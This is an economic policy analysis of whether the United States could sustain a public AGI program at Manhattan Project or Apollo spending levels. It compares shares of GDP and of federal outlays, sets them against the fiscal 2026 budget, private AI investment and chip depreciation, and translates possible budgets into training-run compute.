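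By the end of the fiscal year the economy was a little larger. *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), from the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, puts GDP for July to September at an annual rate of $33.01 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) then raised the estimate of that quarter's growth, which implies about $33.06 trillion. Using the newest figure would add only 2 percent to the amounts based on GDP, and that figure doesn't cover the same period as the outlays.

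### Two conversions that disagree in opposite directions

| Project | Peak share of GDP, % | Same share of GDP now, $ billion a year | Peak share of outlays, % | Same share of outlays now, $ billion a year | Whole project at its cumulative share, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.39 | 126 | 0.92 | 68 | 320 |
| Apollo | 0.48 | 155 | 2.7 | 200 | 1,030 |
| All of NASA, 1960s | 0.76 | 245 | 4.4 | 326 | 1,840 |
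| Interstate highways | 0.5 | 160 | 2.6 | 190 | 3,200 |
| Human Genome Project (US part) | 0.004 | 1.3 | 0.022 | 1.6 | 14 |
| ITER | 0.002–0.004 | 0.6–1.3 | – | – | up to 23 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 0.005 | 1.6 | – | – | 13 |

(ITER and the LHC have no outlays figure because many governments, with budgets of very different sizes, paid for them.)

The methods give different results because the federal budget has changed size relative to the economy. In fiscal 1945 the government spent about 42 percent of GDP, nearly twice today's level. The Manhattan Project's 0.92 percent of outlays was 0.39 percent of GDP then, but the same share of today's budget is 0.21 percent of GDP. In Apollo's peak year, outlays were about 18 percent of GDP, lower than today. Apollo's 2.7 percent of outlays was 0.48 percent of GDP then and would be 0.62 percent today.

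The commonly quoted shares show the same pattern. The bomb's 1 percent of federal outlays would now be $74 billion, or 0.23 percent of GDP, well below the 0.4 percent of GDP it took at the time. Apollo's 2.2 percent of outlays would now be $163 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP, above the 0.4 percent it took then.

The choice between GDP and federal outlays as the base matters much less for a program that peaked when outlays were near their present share of GDP. Federal energy research peaked in 1980, when outlays were about 21 percent of GDP. Its peak share would be $32 billion today by GDP and $37 billion by outlays, and much of that gap could be due to rounding.

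GDP is the better basis for scaling the Manhattan Project to today, because a peacetime program would not be part of a budget enlarged by a world war.

Discretionary spending is a third possible basis for comparison, because Apollo competed for yearly appropriations. Apollo took about 4 percent of discretionary spending in fiscal 1964. The same share today would be about $75 billion, half the amount implied by Apollo's share of GDP.

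Apollo's peak spending is therefore equivalent to $75 billion, $155 billion or $200 billion a year today, depending on the denominator. All three are well above the roughly $42 billion, in 2025 prices, that NASA spent on Apollo in the program's most expensive year.

### A new program beside the old ones

Berg and Ho converted shares of 0.4 and 0.8 percent of GDP to $122 billion and $244 billion for 2025. The same shares now come to about $129 billion and $258 billion. The table compares these amounts with the main parts of the fiscal 2026 budget. The figures for discretionary spending and net interest are projections from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), and the other budget figures are Treasury results.

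| Part of the budget, fiscal 2026 | $ billion | A program of 0.4% of GDP, as % of it | A program of 0.8% of GDP, as % of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outlays | 7,400 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Discretionary outlays | 1,880 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Nondefense discretionary outlays | 996 | 13.0 | 25.9 |
| Defense | 917 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| Net interest | 1,039 | 12.4 | 24.9 |
| Deficit | 1,990 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

NASA's yearly budget is about $25 billion, the National Institutes of Health's is about $48 billion and the Department of Energy's is about $50 billion, more than half of it for nuclear weapons and their cleanup. A program of 0.4 percent of GDP would cost slightly more than all three together. None of these agencies could run it and continue its other work on anything like its present budget.

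The $129 billion looks much more manageable relative to the whole federal budget. Burns reports that total outlays grew by $386 billion in fiscal 2026 alone, about three times that amount. In the same year, the government refunded $145 billion in tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down many of them. The refunds exceeded what the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would come to today, and the government covered them without a vote to raise taxes or cut a program.

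Press reports often give a higher figure for interest. The Treasury counted $1.36 trillion in debt-service costs for 2026, but that includes interest the government credits to its own trust funds, such as Social Security's. Net interest is the better comparison here because it excludes most of those payments. CBO expected net interest to rise by $69 billion in 2026, more than half the cost of the smaller program.

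### What the budget paid for in 1966 and pays for now

Discretionary spending has shrunk as a share of GDP since 1966, while health care spending has grown the most. The table uses Congressional Research Service data, with the administration's spring estimates for 2026.

| Type of spending | 1966, % of GDP | 2026, % of GDP | 1966, % of outlays | 2026, % of outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | 11.5 | 5.9 | 67 | 25 |
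| Social Security | 2.6 | 5.2 | 15 | 22 |
| Medicare | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 14 |
| Other health programs | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1 | 13 |
| Other mandatory programs | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10 | 13 |
| Net interest | 1.2 | 3.2 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 17.2 | 23.5 | 100 | 100 |

Medicare, the health program for people over 65, began paying for care in July 1966, just after NASA's peak fiscal year ended. Its share of GDP is now more than four times NASA's at that peak.

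A program costing 0.4 percent of GDP, the Manhattan Project's share, would have taken 3.5 percent of discretionary spending in 1966. Today it would take almost 7 percent, slightly more than all of NASA took in 1966. It would therefore stand out to an appropriations committee about as much as the entire space program did at its height. A program costing 0.8 percent of GDP would take about twice as large a share of discretionary spending.

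Federal taxes have not risen with spending as a share of GDP, so the government has borrowed the difference. Receipts were 16.8 percent of GDP in 1966, and the $5.40 trillion collected in fiscal 2026 was 16.7 percent. The 1966 deficit was about 0.5 percent of GDP, less than NASA's outlays that year, so President Johnson could have nearly balanced the budget by canceling Apollo. Canceling a program of the same relative size today would cut the deficit by less than a tenth.

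This makes it easier to argue that one more program hardly matters, but it also leaves less room to borrow in an emergency. There are three ways to find $129 billion a year, and Congress could combine them:

- **Cutting other programs.** If the whole amount came from nondefense discretionary spending, everything else in that category would shrink by 13 percent. For a program of 0.8 percent of GDP, the cut would be 26 percent.
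- **Raising taxes.** Federal receipts would have to rise by 2.4 percent, or by 4.8 percent for the larger program.
- **Borrowing.** The deficit would rise from 6.2 to 6.6 percent of GDP, or to 7.0 percent for the larger program. The average over the past fifty years was 3.8 percent. At the 4.1 percent rate that CBO expected on ten-year Treasury notes in 2026, five years of borrowing for the smaller program would leave the government paying about $26 billion a year in extra interest, slightly more than NASA's budget.

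Room for such a program in the federal budget will probably shrink further. CBO projects that, under current law, outlays will reach 24.4 percent of GDP in 2036, while discretionary spending falls to 4.8 percent and debt held by the public rises from 101 to 120 percent. It attributes the growth in outlays to Social Security, Medicare and interest. A program of 0.4 percent of GDP would then equal a twelfth of discretionary spending.

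The administration's plans would leave even less room for a civilian program, because they would lower nondefense discretionary outlays from 3.1 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.0 percent in 2031. They would raise defense outlays from 2.8 to 3.3 percent over the same period. A program costing 0.8 percent of GDP would equal 40 percent of nondefense discretionary spending in 2031, or about a quarter of defense spending.

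### Large sums outside the yearly votes

Congress can fund a new program outside yearly appropriations by providing mandatory funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. In 2025 it used reconciliation to give defense and the Department of Homeland Security extra money worth about 0.6 percent of GDP each, according to the Congressional Research Service.

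Both sums exceed Apollo's peak share, but the money can be spent over several years, so they add less to any one year's outlays. They still show that the current Congress could approve this much without first cutting discretionary programs.

The next attempt has gone badly. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1,115 billion in discretionary funding for national defense and $388 billion in mandatory funding, about $1.5 trillion in total. Republicans hoped to pass $350 billion of the mandatory money through reconciliation. That $350 billion is a little over 1 percent of GDP, between the peak shares of NASA's whole budget and the Marshall Plan.

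*National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that by the end of October, Pentagon officials no longer expected the full amount and were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion. Senior Republican senators had warned that they lacked the votes, and some House Republicans were reluctant to give the military more money. The government had fought a war with Iran that year and needed to replace the weapons it had used, so the request was easier to justify as urgent than most.

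The request also didn't explain how the government would pay for the increase. CBO noted that it contained no proposals affecting revenue and no totals for deficits or debt. The administration did propose cutting nondefense discretionary spending by 10 percent, which would save roughly $100 billion a year. Even if Congress made the full cut and gave all the savings to an AGI program, the money would fall just short of 0.4 percent of GDP.

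### What the government spends on AI now

Current federal spending on AI is far below any of these levels. The exact total is hard to calculate because the budget has no single category for AI, and agencies pay for it through weapons programs, research grants and ordinary software contracts.

Civilian agencies reported spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, about 0.01 percent of GDP. That is a larger share than the Human Genome Project's at its peak, but about a fortieth of the Manhattan Project's.

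Defense spending is larger but harder to classify. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Counting all of that as AI would bring the total to about $16 billion, or 0.05 percent of GDP. The true figure for AI research and computing could be lower, because much of the Pentagon's request is for aircraft and boats, or higher, because the total leaves out the intelligence agencies and AI bought as part of other programs.

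The Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems that can speed up research. The mission is not a program to build AGI. The department announced a little over $320 million for the mission that December, about 0.001 percent of GDP. The United States was giving about the same share to ITER in 2020. A program with the Manhattan Project's share would cost about 400 times as much as the announced funding.

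These figures predate the fiscal 2027 budget, which could change them considerably. The budget request would cut total discretionary funding for science. It would also provide $101 billion in mandatory funding for defense-wide research, development and testing, equal to about 0.3 percent of GDP. If Congress approved that sum and the Pentagon spent most of it on AI within a year, federal AI spending would come close to the Manhattan Project's share. But the $101 billion is for all kinds of military technology, and mandatory funding is the least certain part of the request.

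## Do the precedents show what budget a public AGI program could sustain?

The precedents show that the United States can put 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP into a technical goal for a few years when a rival threatens the country. They are much weaker evidence about how long it would keep paying. The length of funding matters more for AGI than it did for the bomb or the Moon landing, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and have to be replaced.

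Some people think the United States could spend the same share of GDP or the federal budget on a public AGI program as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo, because it has spent that much before. Others think this would be too little, since private companies already spend more on AI. Still others think the two projects were too unlike AGI for their budgets to be much of a guide.

### Feasible because it happened before

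In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put peak spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year in the 2024 economy, and called this "surprisingly small". The chapter was discussing all AI investment, mostly private, which Aschenbrenner thought could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of GDP. To show that this was possible, it cites much larger efforts. Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40 percent of GDP, and the United States borrowed over 60 percent of GDP during the Second World War.

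*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) puts each project's peak-year spending at "about half a percent of GDP", close to the recalculated 0.39 and 0.48 percent. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, and they consider a US national project too dangerous to attempt.

The precedents are sound evidence that the economy could sustain this much spending, but weaker evidence that political support would last. Americans gave up this share of output in the 1960s, when output per person was roughly a third of today's, and in the 1940s, during a world war. But the Manhattan Project stayed above half its peak share for only two years, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding. Apollo stayed above half its peak for seven years. Berg and Ho, who use 0.8 percent,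 explicitly assume ample investment and political support, so their calculation isn't evidence that the support would exist.

### From $244 billion a year to one training run

Berg and Ho wanted to know how much computing NASA's peak share would buy. They measured it by the number of arithmetic operations in a single training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. The calculation has four steps:

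- Three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion. A fifth goes to things other than hardware, which leaves $586 billion.
- The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs 22 billion operations a second per dollar, which implies a price of about $45,000. Berg and Ho assume that chips improve by 30 percent a year, so three years of purchases buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times what the first year's money buys.
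- The result is a fleet that can perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second, equal to about 17 million H100s.
- The fleet runs for 100 days at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Using less precise numbers doubles the rate. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 5,000 times the computing that went into GPT-4.

They also projected Nvidia's sales and got 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States, which they estimated could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. With the same speed and precision as in the first calculation, the total is closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹. That fits their headline forecast of a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027.

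The $244 billion is based on the share spent on all of NASA, whereas the $122 billion for the Manhattan Project covers only the bomb. The size of the training run is proportional to spending, so the Manhattan Project's share would buy about 6 × 10²⁸ operations and Apollo's own 0.48 percent about 7 × 10²⁸. This twofold difference in budget matters less than it seems to. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it doubles in about five months.

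The three years of full spending are a bigger assumption. NASA came close, averaging 0.71 percent of GDP from fiscal 1965 through 1967, but it had taken four years to reach that level from 0.14 percent. The Manhattan Project averaged only 0.30 percent over its three most expensive fiscal years.

### The forecast for 2027, a year early

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 now looks very unlikely. Berg and Ho made the forecast conditional on a national project, and the government has not started one on close to that scale. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 400 times smaller. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in early 2029.

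Even that may be too early. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply points out that the largest ones may have used more.

The hardware is much closer to the forecast than the training runs are. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center, Meta's Prometheus, had the computing power of 760,000 H100s in May 2026. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times as many as it took to train Grok 4. The largest site planned for late 2027 would have the computing power of 3.5 million H100s, enough for about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations in the same time.

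The missing element is pooled computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 1.7 million of these. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing, which implies a world total of 12 to 17 million. The United States could plausibly have 27 million by the end of 2027, but they would be spread across many owners and uses. OpenAI, for example, split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users.

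Electricity would constrain the program more through construction time than through cost. Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. The gas plants to supply it would cost about $8 billion, roughly 1 percent of the three-year budget. But very large power plants have usually taken around five years to build, so the program would depend on the government using its powers to put the program's orders first.

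### Companies already spend more

The economics newsletter Apricitas describes the AI boom as "vastly exceeding the Manhattan or Apollo projects" as a share of the economy. If so, a public program funded at the same share of GDP as those projects might have only a minor place in the field. Estimates of private AI spending in 2026 range from 0.8 percent to about 2.4 percent of GDP, and projections for later years exceed 3 percent. These figures differ mainly because they include different kinds of spending.

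The narrowest estimate for 2026 is in Juniewicz (2026), *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, another Epoch AI analysis. It covers data center construction, networking equipment and computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. Epoch AI counts only the above-trend part as AI spending because the national accounts mix AI servers with ordinary business computers. This method could miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on other computers to pay for it.

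*Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), puts data centers at 0.5 percent in mid-2025. The figure rises to 1 percent with factories for chips and other electronics, and to 5 percent with all business investment in information technology, including software.

Company accounts give higher figures than the national accounts. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested $130.65 billion in data centers in the first quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of about 1.6 percent of GDP, twice Juniewicz's estimate for the same quarter. Much of the gap is probably spending on sites abroad and on cloud computing that the companies would have built anyway.

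For 2026 as a whole, the research firm TS Lombard expects the United States to account for more than 80 percent of $800 billion in global AI investment, according to Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reports forecasts for the hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*. Marcuard Family Office, another investment firm, repeats Apollo's figure for 2026.

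Van Nieuwerburgh's projections are the highest. The September version raised projected total investment for 2025–2032 from $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Goddard, 2026).

| What the estimate covers | Period | % of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers and their equipment | Mid-2025 | 0.5 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
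| AI-related construction, computers and networking | Early 2026 | 0.8 | Juniewicz |
| All computing infrastructure | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Juniewicz |
| AI and data center infrastructure | 2026, forecast | 2 | Roeloffs |
| Four companies' planned capital expenditure, about $700 billion | 2026, forecast | 2.2 | West |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | 2026, forecast | 2.4 | Marcuard Family Office |
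| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | 2027–2029, forecast | 3 | Slok |
| Data centers, equipment and power supply, March draft | 2025–2032 average | 2.8 | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| The same, September version | 2025–2032 average | 3.6 | Goddard |

(Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page gives 1.4 percent instead of 1.5 for all computing infrastructure.)

The projections are less certain than the rest of the table. For the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied the $8.2 billion cost of one 200-megawatt campus by a thousand, because American capacity could grow by "as much as" 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh spread the total over eight years, but that period covers only seven. Over seven years, the annual cost would average about 3.1 percent of GDP.

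Every figure in the table is above the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, so the premise of the argument is right. But the conclusion doesn't follow for a program that only has to match one company. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or 0.15 percent of GDP. A program funded at the Manhattan Project's peak share could pay for that two and a half times over. However, the $50 billion is roughly triple what OpenAI spent in 2025, and if spending tripled again in 2027, it would exceed that share.

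Private spending is also a poor guide to what taxpayers would accept. Investors spend because they expect a return, and they can stop when they no longer expect one. Telecommunications investment reached 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth was, on average, more than one percentage point lower in the year after past investment booms than during them.

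A large public program would also bid against the companies for chips. If private spending is 2 percent of GDP, a public program of 0.4 percent would raise demand by a fifth. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as an emerging bottleneck. Two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's supply of the broader class of memory chips to which it belongs. Some of the public money would therefore go to higher prices instead of more computing.

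Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership to avoid this competition, in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would share the cost of computing. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped to fund, and puts the aircraft's initial research and development at $400 billion. That sum is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole fleet over several decades, so the F-35 is a better precedent for sharing costs than for spending hundreds of billions quickly.

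### Chips age faster than launch pads

NASA still launches Moon rockets from a pad it built for Apollo. AI hardware has a much shorter economic life, and it makes up most of the cost of an AI data center. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of an $8.2 billion campus, the computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion, and the power connection $0.4 billion.

A program that spent 0.4 percent of GDP, about $129 billion, in each of three years and divided it in the same way would end up with about $264 billion of computing equipment. Berg and Ho write off chips over four years. On that schedule, the program would have to spend $66 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of GDP, on replacements to keep the same amount of money invested.

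The program could spend less if it only maintained the same computing power. With chips improving by 30 percent a year, equipment bought four years later would do the same work for about 35 percent of the original price. Replacements would then cost about $23 billion a year, or 0.07 percent of GDP.

But the program would soon fall behind. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a public program matched a company growing at that rate and then stopped adding computing power, it would have about a quarter of the company's a year later. To stay close to the leading companies, the program would need at least half its peak budget for as long as the competition lasted.

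### Threat, goal and customer

The argument that the analogy fails draws on the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research. The comparison covered the threat behind each program, how clear its goal was and who would use the result. The last column of the table applies the same criteria to AGI.

| Test | Bomb and Apollo | Energy research | Public AGI program |
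|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A military enemy or Cold War rival | Mostly economic | Rivalry with China, both military and economic |
| Goal | One clear event | Several, sometimes in conflict | No agreed finish line |
| Customer | The government | Companies and households | The government, companies and households |

Of the conditions that have sustained large public programs, AGI comes closest to meeting that of a perceived threat. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission framed its proposal as a race, and any government would have military concerns about a system that could outthink its generals and engineers. But Belfield expects advanced AI to look more like a long-term challenge, such as climate change, than an immediate crisis. Governments borrowed heavily for the world wars, and to a lesser extent for the financial crisis and COVID-19, but American administrations have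 repeatedly declined to borrow trillions for clean energy.

The comparison is weakest on the goal, because everyone could see whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had reached the Moon, but people disagree about what would count as AGI. The Commission's definition is stricter than most. Staying ahead of China is a goal that is easier to explain to voters, but it has no defined endpoint.

A vague goal might help a program last. Apollo's clear goal made it easy to fund, but also easy to stop once NASA had met it. The nuclear weapons program had no defined endpoint, and the United States spent more than half a percent of GDP a year on it for around four decades. Energy research had too many goals to inspire a crash program, but Congress was still funding it 35 years later. The Research Service's tests therefore seem better at explaining how high spending rose than how long it continued.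 They are also based on only three programs, whose results were already known.

AGI looks more like energy than like the atomic bomb because it has private customers. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people, and companies are already building the technology for them. In 1942 nobody was selling atomic bombs, so the government didn't have to justify entering a market that companies already served.

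Wellerstein objects to how the Manhattan Project worked as well as how much it cost. Secrecy was its overriding policy, so a public call for another Manhattan Project is close to a contradiction. Secrecy also allowed the project's purpose to drift. The bomb began as a deterrent against Germany and became a weapon to use against Japan, and fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy on it. Soviet spies still infiltrated the project. Wellerstein would accept another such project only if there were an existential threat comparable to the feared Nazi bomb.

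An AGI program could not hide its budget even if Congress wanted it to. The Manhattan Project took about 1 percent of defense spending in its costliest year, but a program costing 0.4 percent of GDP would now equal 14 percent of the defense budget. The program's buildings would be just as hard to hide, since Epoch AI already tracks the computing power of dozens of data centers and often names their users.

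Advocates can answer that they want the Manhattan Project's scale without its secrecy, and that AGI in a rival's hands meets Wellerstein's own condition. That is a reasonable reply to the ethical objection, but secrecy protected the bomb's funding from Congress, and an open program would lose that protection. Wellerstein's preferred model is more like the Human Genome Project, which brought government laboratories, universities and companies together in the open. At that project's peak share of GDP, however, an AGI program would get $1.3 billion a year, less than 3 percent of OpenAI's computing budget.

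### What would keep the money coming?

**Public opinion.** Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. These figures don't show whether people would pay for a public program, since worried people might oppose one or prefer it to leaving the technology to companies. A more useful poll would state the cost, as Gallup did for the Moon in 1961. A program of 0.4 percent of GDP would cost about $375 per person a year. Congress funded Apollo even though most Americans in the Gallup poll opposed paying for it, so an unfavorable answer would not rule out an AGI program.

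On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. These votes were about nearby construction, mostly in places where opponents had already organized, so they don't measure national opinion on federal spending.

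Other American projects seem to have survived because their benefits were spread across many districts. But a member of Congress whose voters have just rejected a data center has little reason to want one in the district, and a finished data center employs few people. A public AGI program could also spread money through chip factories, power equipment and university research, but computing would still take most of the budget.

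Rivalry with China is probably the strongest force in favor of a large program, since fear of the Soviet Union sustained nuclear spending for decades. That rivalry could weaken. After meeting President Xi in November 2026, President Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), but he gave no details. An American program could also intensify the rivalry. Barnett and Scher warn that it might draw China into an arms race or provoke threats of sabotage. Either reaction would make it easier to get money from Congress.

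An AI system can earn back its cost, unlike the bomb or Apollo. An opinion article at interest.co.nz puts Anthropic's rumored revenue at around $60 billion a year. That is 0.19 percent of GDP, or nearly half the cost of a program that spends 0.4 percent of GDP. But serving customers also takes chips. If half the revenue went to serving them, about $30 billion a year would remain.

The government would also have to win those customers from companies, or take the companies over. The same article cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion in new annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its expected computing. That is more than 30 times Anthropic's rumored revenue, so companies would have strong reason to fight a public competitor.

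A tax on AI data centers would be closer to how the country paid for the interstates. TS Lombard forecasts about $640 billion of American spending in 2026, so a 5 percent levy would raise $32 billion and a 10 percent levy $64 billion. The same rates would raise only about two fifths as much on Juniewicz's narrower count. Revenue would also fall if the boom faded, and a reserved tax can fall behind the spending it was meant to cover, as happened with the Highway Trust Fund.

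### Three budgets

The budget that the precedents support depends on political conditions. The table gives the federal cost in the fiscal 2026 economy. The last column applies Berg and Ho's formula to three years of spending, with all the computing going to one 100-day run.

| Condition | % of GDP a year | $ billion a year | How long | Possible training run, operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.4–0.8 | 129–258 | 2–7 years | 6 × 10²⁸ to 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
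| Dedicated revenue | 0.1–0.3 | 32–97 | Decades, if the revenue lasts | 1.6 × 10²⁸ to 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Ordinary science funding | 0.01–0.04 | 3–13 | Decades, with yearly votes | 1.6 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ |

The crisis range assumes that most of Congress sees a rival's progress as an urgent threat and is willing to borrow. Its low end comes from the Manhattan Project and its high end from NASA as a whole, and the durations are how many years each stayed above half its peak. A government that thought its survival was at stake could go higher, since the Marshall Plan reached 1.7 percent of GDP and nuclear weapons reached 3 percent or more.

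The low end for dedicated revenue assumes a 5 percent levy on TS Lombard's total. The high end assumes a 10 percent levy plus $30 billion from selling access to the system, which together equal 0.29 percent of GDP, about the average spent on the interstates over 35 years. Both ends also assume that the levy doesn't drive data centers abroad and that private investment stays near its 2026 level. If investment halved, the levy's income would halve too, possibly when the program needed help.

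The range for ordinary science funding assumes no emergency and no special source of money. Civilian agencies already spend about 0.01 percent of GDP on AI research, and federal energy research averaged 0.04 percent over 35 years. Artemis falls between the two. Congress might allow a brief rise to 0.1 percent, the peak that energy research reached in 1980. Even with a small share, the program could still be canceled, as the Superconducting Super Collider was.

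Sharing the cost with allies would allow a larger program under any of these budgets. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan have a combined GDP roughly equal to that of the United States. If every participant paid in proportion to GDP, as CERN's members roughly do, the United States would pay about half. But the allies would want a say in how the program used its system, and ITER shows that any one legislature can withhold its country's contribution.

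Even the smallest budget in the table would, on paper, buy a training run larger than Grok 4's. But the cost of one run is a poor guide to the cost of building AGI, because a serious program would also need computing for thousands of experiments and for running the finished system. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026, which covers all of these uses, is about four times the top of the science range and falls inside the revenue range. If the company tripled its spending twice more, it would reach $450 billion in 2028, well above the crisis range.
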